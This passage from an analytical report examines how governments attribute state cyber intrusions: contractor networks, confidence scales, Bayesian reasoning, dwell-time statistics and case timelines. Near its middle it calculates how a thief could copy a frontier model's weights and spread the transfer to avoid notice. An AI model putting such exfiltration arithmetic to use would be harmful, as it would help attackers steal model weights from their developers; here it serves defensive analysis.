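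The department also had to correct its announcement, which originally listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among QTFY's "victims". The Hacker News (2026), which updated its story after the correction, quotes the department as calling them "targets". The difference matters because the attempts on NASA in 2019 failed. An official attribution may correctly identify who was responsible but misstate what they achieved.

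The official attribution came seven years after those attempts. The FBI had searched the Google accounts by early 2021, so it may have privately identified some of the people involved long before it named the company.

### Ordering, paying, knowing and tolerating

If the thief of the turbine drawings had worked through QTRouter, investigators who recognised the network could not be sure that the Chinese government took them, because QTFY also had customers outside the government. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company sold other operators access to its system, and that its hackers bought and sold access to victims' networks through freelance brokers. An FBI official told reporters that the company sells both stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies.

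The ministry might therefore have ordered the theft, or another customer might have. QTFY might instead have taken the drawings on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. Proof that the ministry pays the company would not show which of these happened.

A government can be involved in an intrusion in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

| The government's part | Evidence that would show it | Example |
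|---|---|---|
| Its own staff did it | Photographs or personnel records of the operators | Cozy Bear, if de Volkskrant's account is right |
| It ordered it | A message or contract that names the target | A ministry hires a contractor to steal the turbine drawings |
| It paid the intruders | Bank records | The Ministry of State Security and QTFY's employer |
| It knew | Intercepted messages or officials' own searches | Russian officers looking for news of a coming attack |
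| It tolerated it | Repeated refusal to act on evidence from other countries | A gang that police leave alone while it robs foreigners |

Payment is the most ambiguous of these. A ministry that pays for the drawings of a particular turbine has in effect given an instruction, and Chen and colleagues read international law as making the state responsible in that case. The state probably would not be responsible if the ministry paid a monthly fee for access to a relay network, or bought the drawings after the theft. The bank records could look the same in all three cases, so investigators would also need the contract or the messages about the payment.

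Criminals whom a state merely tolerates are even harder to tie to it, because the state may not pay them. In Lin's scenario, the Russian officer only mentions a problem to his friend over dinner. A gang may also do the state a favour without being asked, in the hope of staying out of prison. When police fail to arrest the gang, outsiders can't easily tell whether the state is protecting it or the police are corrupt or uninterested. Some states also hide their role by running websites in the name of activists, as the Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry did.

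The wording of an official attribution often shows how close a link to a government the evidence supports. In May 2025 the Dutch services attributed attacks on the Dutch police and NATO to a new group, Laundry Bear. They said the Russian state "most likely" supported it, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hackers Broke Into Police and NATO Networks* (2025). Support might mean money, equipment or protection, so the wording leaves open whether Moscow chose the targets. US prosecutors alleged a closer link in April 2024, when they charged four Iranians with a campaign against more than a dozen American companies and two government departments. The Justice Department's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* describes those intrusions as carried out on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

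Charges like these deserve more weight than a press statement because they usually commit the government to particular people, dates and acts. But an indictment requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction does, and the defence cannot respond before it is issued. The seizure of QTFY's domains also required only probable cause, but an agent had to swear to the facts and a judge had to accept them. Prosecutors can also leave out intelligence they don't want to reveal in court. If the best evidence that a state gave the orders is an intercepted communication, the indictment may give detailed evidence of what the hackers did but only assert whom they did it for.

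### What companies and governments can see

Security companies often have a better view of the intrusions themselves than governments do. Mandiant could compare APT1's behaviour in the networks of 141 victims, most of whom would probably not have let a government look inside. Network operators can also see traffic between machines that no single victim sees. By the time the department made its announcement, researchers at the American operator Lumen had tracked QTFY for more than 18 months and worked with the FBI for about a year. They described the group as a "digital quartermaster" that supplied other hackers.

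Governments are better placed than security companies to connect an intrusion to its sponsor. Security companies have no files of foreign agents' faces to compare a photograph with, and would generally break the law if they hacked into a camera in Moscow to take one. But a government's powers depend on where the records are. The FBI could use warrants against QTFY because the group had Gmail accounts, paid through PayPal and registered a domain in Phoenix. A Dutch or Japanese investigator would have had to ask the United States for the same records. If the group had used only Chinese services, the FBI might have had to rely on spies or on breaking into the company's computers.

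When states use contractors, companies depend more on governments for the final step of attribution. A company such as Lumen can map a relay network and may be able to show that an intruder used it on a particular day. But the contractor's accounts and messages may be the only record of which customer that was and whether a ministry had asked for the files. Investigators can read those records only if someone leaks, seizes or steals them.

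## How certain are attributions, and how is certainty expressed?

Intelligence agencies have official vocabularies for saying how sure they are of a judgement, such as that a government was behind an intrusion. These vocabularies separate how likely the judgement is to be true from how sound the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst may think a country is probably responsible but also know that one new document could change her mind.

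### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives American analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a percentage range. British analysts use a similar list, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
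| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The lists differ in places. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. Agencies fix these meanings because readers otherwise supply their own. In a CIA survey, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible". Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* mentions a dispute over whether such words suit attribution, since the intrusion has already happened. The British yardstick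 explicitly covers past events, in which case the probability describes what the analyst knows about the event.

Analysts rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood. Under ODNI's rules, this rating may depend on the number and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the subject. British analysts assess the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence.

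The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises the more specific definitions in ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution. High confidence means that investigators have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that they find the evidence clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to one actor but has significant gaps. These definitions partly blur the distinction between the two scales, because investigators who say they have no reasonable doubt are also saying that the accusation is very probably true.

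The scales for probability and confidence were never fully separable. The National Intelligence University (2024), a college for American intelligence staff, gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in the judgement. The second statement contradicts the first, because a probability so close to 100% needs strong evidence. The university's paper, which draws on information up to April 2019, also found that agencies disagreed about what justifies each level of confidence. All of them gave most weight to the sources, but only some considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Most analysts seemed to settle for "moderate" confidence.

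Security companies use the same three words but each define them in their own way. Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* reserves "high" for judgements with consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps and little potential for deception, and warns that even these may be wrong. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a method for scoring each piece of evidence and testing the conclusion against rival explanations. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of well-known cases, found no standard method and no common measure of confidence. One company may therefore express "high" confidence in an attribution where another would express "moderate" confidence.

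### Reading real statements

Only a few of governments' public attributions give a level of confidence or likelihood, according to *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a comparison of several countries by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. When the United States accused Russia in October 2016 of hacking the Democratic National Committee, its intelligence agencies said they were "confident", according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. That word could mean moderate or high confidence.

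The Dutch services' statement that the Russian state "most likely" supported Laundry Bear is also ambiguous. It may mean that Russian support is very likely, or only that it is more likely than any other explanation. If three suspects have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being guilty, the first is the most likely culprit but has a 60% chance of being innocent.

The verbs in an attribution need as much care as the adverbs, because they also convey certainty. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people. The government made no formal accusation, although its intelligence director, James Clapper, said one had to "kind of salute the Chinese". Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike as saying he could "confirm" that the intruders were "affiliated with the Chinese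 government". "Confirm" suggests a second, independent finding, but CrowdStrike had received some of its indicators from the US government. "Affiliated" could describe an army officer or a contractor.

Hedges also tend to disappear when others repeat a statement. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined spyware sent to Mexican journalists and lawyers. It had "no conclusive evidence" against specific agencies, but thought one or more of the spyware maker's government customers in Mexico were the "likely" operators. Eichensehr writes in the main text that Citizen Lab accused the Mexican government, and includes the qualification only in a footnote.

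Some officials claim more certainty than their own scale allows. SC Media's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, calling the attributions that the White House announces from its podium "100 percent". His examples were the hack of Sony Pictures, which Washington blamed on North Korea, and NotPetya, destructive malware that it blamed on Russia. ODNI's scale stops at 99%, and Joyce acknowledged that complete confidence is hard to reach. His remark is good evidence that the White House waits until officials have no doubts, but not of how often those officials are right.

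### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the possibility of forgery affects the certainty of an attribution. The numbers here are hypothetical.

Two countries, A and B, are the only suspects, and each is equally likely at the start. Investigators then find code that matches one of A's earlier tools. The probability of such a match is 0.4 if A did it and 0.02 if B did it. To find A's new probability, they multiply each suspect's starting probability by the probability of the evidence and take A's share of the total:

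(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95

The match raised the probability that A was the intruder from 50% to about 95%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that B, if it was the intruder, would plant the match to frame A. The probability of a match if B did it then rises about sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.12. The same match now raises A's probability only to about 77%.

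More matching code would not necessarily strengthen the case against A. Suppose investigators find a second, equally telling match, and a forger would have planted both. If A did it, the probability of both matches is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If B did it, it is about 0.10, nearly all of it from forgery. The probability that A did it drops again, to about 61%, because a forger would always leave both traces and A would often leave only one.

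A different kind of evidence, which B would find hard to forge, restores the case against A. Suppose investigators obtain the payment records for the command server and find a bank card that someone has used for years in A's capital. They put the probability of finding such a card at 0.5 if A did it and 0.05 if B did it, whether or not B planted the code. Together, the first code match and the card raise the probability that A did it to about 97%.

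The example also shows why analysts state confidence separately from likelihood. The 10% chance of forgery is a guess. Based on the code match alone, the probability that A is responsible would be 91% if the chance of forgery were 2%, and 56% if it were 30%. An analyst might therefore call A "likely" to be responsible but say that her confidence is low, because the judgement depends on a number that nobody knows. With the card as well, A's probability stays between 93% and 99% over the same range of guesses, so she can give both a higher probability and a higher confidence level. All of these probabilities assume that the culprit is A or B, and they are too high if the analyst has overlooked a third country that could be responsible.

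### The unknown error rate

Nobody knows what share of public attributions is wrong. Measuring it would require an independent way to establish who was responsible in each case. This is usually missing, because the accused government denies involvement and the suspects stay in their own country, out of reach of a court. Tests of automated attribution tools have the same problem. The error rate would also depend on whether the accusation names a machine, a person or a state.

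Agreement among investigators is weaker evidence than it looks. Several companies endorsed CrowdStrike's attribution of the Democratic Party hack to Russia. If each started from the same malware and the same published history of the hacking group, an early mistake in that history would have misled them all.

Outsiders cannot check secret evidence. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) write that if a government publishes too little evidence, others doubt its accusation, but if it publishes too much, it exposes its sources. Davis and colleagues propose an independent body without government members that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. They concede that it could not always reach high confidence without government intelligence.

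Derian-Toth and colleagues also compiled a dataset of publicly attributed state operations up to March 2020, in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 75%. The dataset counts accusations, so this share may or may not reflect who hacks most. It draws on English-language sources, and the US government and American companies, which seldom accuse the United States, make the most accusations in it. Researchers outside government have named other states, including Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An analyst who takes the 75% as a starting probability will lean towards blaming one of the four countries, and that conclusion may then be counted as another case in the next dataset.

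Later evidence has strengthened some attributions. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed that intruders were copying files. Davis and colleagues recount how he worked for months with telephone companies and police in the United States and West Germany until the intruders were identified and arrested. In 2017 Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada, pleaded guilty in an American court to breaking into email accounts for an officer of Russia's FSB. The leaked account of the Dutch operation in Moscow supports what security companies had concluded about Cozy Bear, although it came from sources on the accusing side.

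Famous cases can remain unresolved for much longer. Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site in 2009 and 2010, is by most accounts the work of the United States and Israel, but Chen and colleagues still treated its attribution as unproved in 2025.

These confirmations show that investigators can get the answer right, but not how often they get it wrong. A guilty plea or a leak may confirm a correct accusation, whereas a false one will probably just be denied, as most correct ones are. Even a fair sample would have to be large. If 20 randomly chosen attributions all proved correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

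### How much certainty is enough?

Without a known error rate, people who act on an attribution have to consider the consequences of a mistake. Chen and colleagues list four legal standards of proof. Prima facie evidence supports a claim until somebody rebuts it. A preponderance of the evidence makes the claim more convincing than its opposite, and clear and convincing evidence makes it highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt. Which standard applies, if any, depends on the purpose of the attribution.

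| Purpose | Certainty needed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A defender's own use | Enough to choose a defence | The defender |
| Public statement | No legal minimum | Anyone, if the accuser publishes evidence |
| Sanctions | No common standard | Varies by country |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | A court |
| Use of force in self-defence | Perhaps clear and convincing | Other states, and possibly a court afterwards |

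A company that wants to keep an intruder out can act on a guess, since a wrong guess wastes little more than some effort. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* treats attribution as a matter of degree, and a defender can stop once the answer is useful. Eichensehr points out that knowing the intruder is a state helps a defender predict which files the intruder will want.

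A government that makes a public accusation risks its reputation and its relations with the accused, but it does not have to meet a legal test. Chen and colleagues found that no state that has published its views on the law accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence, though Russia has said that accusers should supply technical proof. A false accusation that leads to no further action may not be unlawful. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless treats an official statement without supporting evidence as more authoritative than a security company's documented report, and it ranks indictments and court findings higher still.

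*Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* (Broeders, De Busser and Pawlak, 2020) treats criminal law, international law and policy as separate systems with their own rules. Sanctions draw on more than one of these systems. International law allows a state to take merely unfriendly measures without proving any prior wrong, and the European members of Chen's group find no set standard of evidence for such measures. But governments usually impose sanctions on named people or companies, so the evidence has to identify more than a country. A criminal court also needs a named person, but it may convict the hacker without deciding which state hired him.

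The standard of proof for using force in self-defence is unsettled. Eichensehr finds some support for a "clear and convincing" standard in the opinions of the International Court of Justice and in what states have done. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United States told the UN Security Council that it had "clear and compelling information" about Al Qaeda's role. It is uncertain, however, whether states think the law obliges them to meet this standard. In a 2007 genocide case, the court demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. ODNI's guide also uses the words "clear and convincing" to describe moderate confidence, but analysts assign that confidence level themselves, with nobody to argue the other side.

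A state may need more certainty to take countermeasures than to use force in self-defence, even though force is the graver response. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim state may take in reply to a wrongful one. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* reproduces Jeremy Davis's argument, from a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, that the law excuses no mistake about whom a countermeasure hits. In effect, he argues, this demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a state that uses force in self-defence need only have acted reasonably. Davis would instead require a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence for force. Chen and colleagues report that most lawyers favour some sliding scale of this kind. Governments have been vaguer. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia for reasonable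 rather than absolute certainty.

The European and Chinese members of Chen's group also disagree about whether a government may base a public attribution on evidence it obtained illegally. The Chinese members would not allow it. The Europeans would, provided that the attribution is correct and the government is held responsible separately for how it got the evidence. The surest attributions may come from breaking into the intruder's own network, as the Dutch reportedly did in Moscow. If such break-ins are unlawful, which is disputed, the Chinese members' rule would exclude some of the best evidence a government can have.

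## How long do state intruders go undetected?

Investigators can start only once someone notices the intrusion, and spies often stay in a network for months before anyone does. Mandiant, now part of Google, publishes yearly statistics on the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026*, which covers its 2025 investigations, reports a median dwell time (the time an intruder is in a network before being detected) of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For intrusions that Mandiant judged to be espionage, the median was 122 days.

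### What the medians cover

The overall median is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected, because most of the intruders it covers probably weren't spies. Of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 16% were espionage groups and 41% were criminals, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026, executive edition). Many criminals want the victim to know they are there. In 14% of all cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the intruder, usually through a ransom note, after a median of seven days.

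Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, after a median of nine days. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted them to another 34%, after a median of 25 days. Outsiders mostly discover intrusions that the victim's own defences have missed, so the longer median doesn't mean that they are slow. In the remaining 14%, the intruders announced themselves, for example with a ransom note. Spies won't do that, so a victim of espionage has to rely on its own staff or on outsiders. If the announced intrusions are excluded, outsiders discovered about 40% of the rest, but that share still includes many criminal cases.

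Mandiant also gives a median of 122 days for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names to earn money for their government. It reports this median separately from the one for hackers, and the two happen to be equal. The IT workers are a different problem from hackers because the victim gives them a password on their first day. Several kept their jobs for more than a year.

The overall median dwell time was 416 days in 2011, 146 in 2015 and 24 in 2020. Defenders have improved, and victims now discover about half of intrusions themselves, compared with 6% in 2011. But extortion also shortens the median, because extortionists reveal themselves when they demand money. The fall from 416 days to 14 therefore does not show that defenders catch spies 30 times faster.

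### Intrusions missing from the figures

Mandiant's published median detection times cover only intrusions that somebody detected and then asked it to investigate. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, which would make the medians too high. The medians also leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, which makes them too low, and for espionage this is probably the larger error.

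Suppose Mandiant investigates nine espionage cases, with dwell times of 10, 30, 60, 90, 122, 200, 300, 400 and 700 days. The median is the fifth number, 122. Now suppose there are four more intrusions that nobody has found. Their dwell times are still growing, and if all four eventually exceed 700 days, the median of the 13 is the seventh number, 300. If there were ten undiscovered intrusions instead of four, they would make up more than half of the total, and the true median could be longer than any dwell time Mandiant had recorded. The undiscovered intrusions could include one in which the thief copied a single file and left the same afternoon.

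Nobody knows how many state intrusions there are. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, wrote in January 2025 that the Chinese intrusions her staff had found were "likely just the tip of the iceberg". Cybersecurity Dive reports that she also said officials didn't know the size of the iceberg.

The figures also depend on when defenders find old intrusions. An intrusion that began in 2023 and was still undetected at the end of 2024 is left out of the median for both years, but raises the 2025 median if someone finds it then. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and to the North Korean workers. Some of that rise may come from better detection, because defenders who start finding more old intrusions will report longer dwell times for a while.

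### BRICKSTORM: devices that nobody watches

In September 2025 Google described a campaign against American law firms, technology companies and software providers. The intruders used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed undetected for 393 days on average (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). *Another BRICKSTORM* attributes the campaign to UNC5221 and related groups with suspected links to China. Because the 393 days are an average rather than a median, a few very long intrusions may have raised the figure, and it is not directly comparable with the 122 days.

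The intruders went undetected for so long mainly because they put the backdoor on network devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Many of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies usually install on laptops and ordinary servers, and security teams often leave them off their inventories and don't collect their logs. From these devices, the intruders logged in to the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. They used valid passwords that the malware on the network devices had probably captured.

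From such a server they could copy an entire virtual machine, including one that held the company's passwords. Any monitoring software copied with it never ran, because the intruders never switched the copy on. They took the files they wanted directly from its disk.

Some victims discovered BRICKSTORM by searching old backups. In several cases, only the backups still held a copy because the intruders had deleted it from the live systems. Yoder and colleagues found no command-server domain that the intruders had used against more than one victim, so the domains found at one victim were little help in detecting the intruders at another. Google therefore published a scanning program and advised companies to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a firewall logging in to an employee's computer. It expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's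 *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

Detection did not always end the intrusion either. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. If the investigators had missed it, a new period of undetected access would have begun during the investigation.

### Volt Typhoon: real passwords and little activity

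Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for "at least five years", according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies issued as an advisory in February 2024. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications companies. The agencies call the group Chinese and state-sponsored, which China denies.

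Government investigators found the evidence of long access while responding to intrusions at these companies, and security companies contributed observations. The US government and its industry partners had first described the group publicly in May 2023. CISA, the NSA and the FBI then established that the activity described in May was part of a broader campaign.

Volt Typhoon mostly used software already on its victims' systems and the real accounts of employees and administrators. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would look odd. It also deleted selected log entries. Because passwords expire, it came back to steal new ones. At one victim it probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years.

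Between these visits the group did very little. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, not collecting secrets, and they saw little sign that it copied data other than passwords and network information. Five years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a thief could stay unnoticed. A thief has to find the files and move them out, and each step gives the defenders a chance to notice him. The BRICKSTORM intruders, who took emails and source code, are a closer comparison.

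### Salt Typhoon: noticed before anyone understood it

In early October 2024, news organisations reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Salt Typhoon had entered American telephone and internet companies, according to Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). The *Wall Street Journal* dated the first intrusions to mid-2023 or earlier, according to SANS NewsBites' *More Salt Typhoon Victims; US Sanctions Chinese Company for Aiding Flax Typhoon* (2025). If so, about 15 months or more passed before the public knew. In December 2024 American officials said the campaign had been under way for up to two years.

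CISA noticed the group before the telephone companies did. It saw the group on federal agencies' networks, and at the time took it for a separate campaign with another name. CISA staff connected activity at two agencies, and security companies sent tips. Law enforcement used this information to obtain copies of servers that the intruders had rented. The copies showed how far the campaign reached, and officials could then warn known or suspected victim companies.

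The case shows how hard it can be to tell when an intrusion was detected. CISA noticed an intruder before it knew the intruder was Salt Typhoon, and its discovery did not keep the group out of the telephone companies. Easterly declined to say when CISA first saw the group. Without that date or the dates when the companies noticed their own intrusions, outsiders can't work out how long the intrusions went undetected or how long the government then took to identify the group.

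### When the logs run out

Companies delete old logs to save space, so a long dwell time also means lost evidence. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard retention period. If the turbine maker in the invented case had kept its logs for that long and detected the officer after 122 days, the espionage median, the officer's entry on 3 March would have been detected on 3 July. The oldest surviving log entries would then date from 4 April.

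| Date | Days before detection | What happened | Still in the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 122 | The hiring-plan email arrives and the malware first contacts the command server | No |
| 25 March | 100 | The officer first uses an engineer's stolen password | No |
| 4 April | 90 | The surviving entries begin | Yes |
| May and June | 63 to 3 | The officer copies the drawings | Yes |

The investigators can see the theft but not how the officer got in. They no longer have a record of the first internet address he used or of the email, which might have linked this intrusion to the one at the university. They also can't rule out that he copied other files in March. If the company takes another ten days to stop its systems from deleting old log entries, it will also lose the earliest ten days of the surviving April logs.

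With a dwell time of 393 days, deleting logs after 90 days would erase the record of the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion. Yoder and colleagues write that BRICKSTORM victims' logs had often expired before anyone discovered the intrusion, so investigators struggled to establish how the intruders had got in.

Missing logs can also shorten the dwell time investigators record. If the earliest trace they find of the officer is from 4 April, they may report 90 days instead of 122. Other records sometimes fill the gap. Backups may hold old copies of the malware, and Windows servers keep a separate list of connections that often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. But an intruder can falsify the dates on files and clear a machine's logs, and network devices have little room to store logs.

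Mandiant advises companies to keep administrators' logs from network devices for at least a year, and to send logs immediately to a central store that an intruder on the device can't reach. A year of logs would cover all of the 122-day intrusion, but not all of the average BRICKSTORM case. Keeping logs longer won't help where a device never recorded the activity.

### Copying takes less time than detection

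Dwell time does not show whether the defenders noticed the intruder before or after he took anything. Copying can be quick. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, a BRICKSTORM intruder copied a virtual machine between 03:37 and 03:42 and deleted the copy at 04:05. He made this copy inside the victim's network, and moving files out usually takes longer.

A thief could move a frontier model's terabytes of weights out quickly. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, or just under two days at a tenth of that speed. Such a sudden transfer might set off an alarm. A thief who expected to stay for 122 days could make the transfer less conspicuous by spreading it over the whole period at about 1.5 megabits per second, which is less than a high-definition video stream normally uses.

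Even fast detection may come too late. A developer that noticed an intruder after nine days, the median for victims who discover the intrusion themselves, would have detected it far sooner than the typical victim of espionage. But if the intruder had reached the weights in the first week and copied them over a weekend, the developer would already have lost them, though it might still be able to find out who took them.

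## How long after detection does a government name the state?

In the well-known espionage cases below, a government typically took about eight months after detection to name the state responsible, compared with about seven weeks for sabotage. Individual cases ranged from four days to more than two and a half years, and some governments never made a formal accusation.

### Twenty cases

For each intrusion, the table gives the first formal statement in which a government, or a body it set up, tied the intrusion to a state or to hackers from that state. It leaves out interviews and passing remarks. The lag is the time from detection to that statement. Where nobody has published a detection date, the lag is counted from the day the intrusion became public, so the real lag is longer.

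| Case (country blamed) | Entry | Detected | First named by a company, analyst or the press | First official attribution | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | | | | | |
| US personnel office, OPM (China) | May 2014 | 15 April 2015 | 4 June 2015 | None | None |
| Democratic National Committee (Russia) | Summer 2015 | Late April 2016 | 14 June 2016 | 7 October 2016 | About 160 |
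| Equifax, a credit agency (China) | May 2017 | 29 July 2017 | None firm | 10 February 2020 | 926 |
| SolarWinds (Russia) | 2019 | Public on 8 December 2020 | 8 December 2020 | 5 January 2021 | At least 28 |
| Microsoft Exchange (China) | January 2021 | January 2021 | 2 March 2021 | 19 July 2021 | About 190 |
| UK Electoral Commission (China) | August 2021 | October 2022 | March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | About 525 |
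| Czech foreign ministry (China) | 2022 | Not published | None | 28 May 2025 | Unknown |
| Storm-0558, US officials' email (China) | 15 May 2023 | 16 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 2 April 2024 | 291 |
| Salt Typhoon, US telephone companies (China) | Mid-2023 or earlier | Public on 25 September 2024 | 25 September 2024 | 25 October 2024 | At least 30 |
| German air traffic control (Russia) | August 2024 | Public in early September 2024 | September 2024 | 12 December 2025 | About 465 |
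| **Sabotage** | | | | | |
| Sony Pictures (North Korea) | Autumn 2014 | 24 November 2014 | 28 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| WannaCry (North Korea) | 12 May 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 15 May 2017 | 18 December 2017 | 220 |
| NotPetya (Russia) | April 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 30 June 2017 (group only) | 1 July 2017 | 4 |
| Olympic Destroyer (Russia) | Late 2017 | 9 February 2018 | 24 February 2018 | 19 October 2020 | 983 |
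| Viasat, a satellite network (Russia) | February 2022 | 24 February 2022 | 24 March 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 |
| Polish power grid (Russia) | 2025 | 29 December 2025 | None | Mid-January 2026 | About 16 |
| **Theft of cryptocurrency** | | | | | |
| Ronin (North Korea) | By March 2022 | 29 March 2022 | None | 14 April 2022 | 16 |
| Harmony (North Korea) | By June 2022 | 24 June 2022 | 29 June 2022 | 23 January 2023 | 213 |
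| DMM Bitcoin (North Korea) | Spring 2024 | 31 May 2024 | July 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 206 |
| Bybit (North Korea) | 4 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | 5 |

The medians are as follows.

| Type | Cases with a lag | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 8 | About 240 days | 28 to 926 days |
| Sabotage | 6 | 50 days | 4 to 983 days |
| Theft of cryptocurrency | 4 | 111 days | 5 to 213 days |

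These are famous cases, most of them American, so they aren't a fair sample of state intrusions. The groups are also so small that the choice of date for one case can change the median substantially. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, while Britain and the United States did so after 233 days, in February 2018. Using the later date would raise the median for sabotage from 50 days to 148. The median for theft means little, because two of the four attributions came within about two weeks and the other two after about seven months.

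Some of the official statements also name a state less clearly than a date in a table suggests. The one for Storm-0558 came from a review board of officials and outside experts, which described the group as affiliated with China. A Norwegian case was too vague to include. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) describes how hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in April 2025 and released water for several hours. In August the head of the country's security police spoke of "pro-Russian cyber actors", a term that could also describe hackers who support Russia but don't work for it.

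The effects of sabotage are visible, so the victim's government has to say something while the public is still asking who did it. Espionage does not usually create this pressure. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of US criminal charges against state hackers, notes that attacks with an immediate public impact put pressure on the US government to respond quickly. Governments have also concentrated on naming saboteurs, according to SWP's *The Attribution Dividend*.

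In most of the espionage cases, companies or newspapers had named the state within about two months of detection or disclosure. So for much of the remaining lag, the public already had a suspect but the government had not confirmed it. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019) likewise finds that attributions from outside government tend to come sooner. But these don't seem to make governments attribute attacks sooner. Lee (2021), in *Strategic Publicity?*, compiled the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020 and found that private companies' attributions had no systematic effect on when the government made its own.

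### The cases that have no date

The median of 240 days excludes the personnel office intrusion because the US government never formally accused China of it. This exclusion makes governments look faster than they are. The lag in that case is still growing and is already longer than any other in the table, so it ranks as the longest. Including it raises the median to 291 days, the fifth of nine values.

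In February 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, announced charges over Equifax and mentioned the personnel records in a list of other Chinese thefts. If that remark counted as naming China, the lag would be 1,762 days, still the longest in the table, and the median would again be 291.

The theft of records from the health insurer Anthem, discovered in January 2015, is a similar case. US prosecutors charged a member of a China-based hacking group in May 2019, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they did not allege in the indictment that the hack was carried out for a state's benefit. Adding Anthem to the list as another case without a formal attribution would raise the median to about 380 days.

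The lag between detection and attribution is unknown for the intrusion into the Czech foreign ministry. On 28 May 2025 the Czech government announced that a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security had been in one of the ministry's unclassified networks since 2022. It cited a "high degree of certainty" but did not say when it had discovered the intruders, so identifying them may have taken a few weeks or nearly three years. Measuring from the day of disclosure, as for Salt Typhoon, would give an absurd lag of zero, because the government disclosed the intrusion and attributed it in the same announcement.

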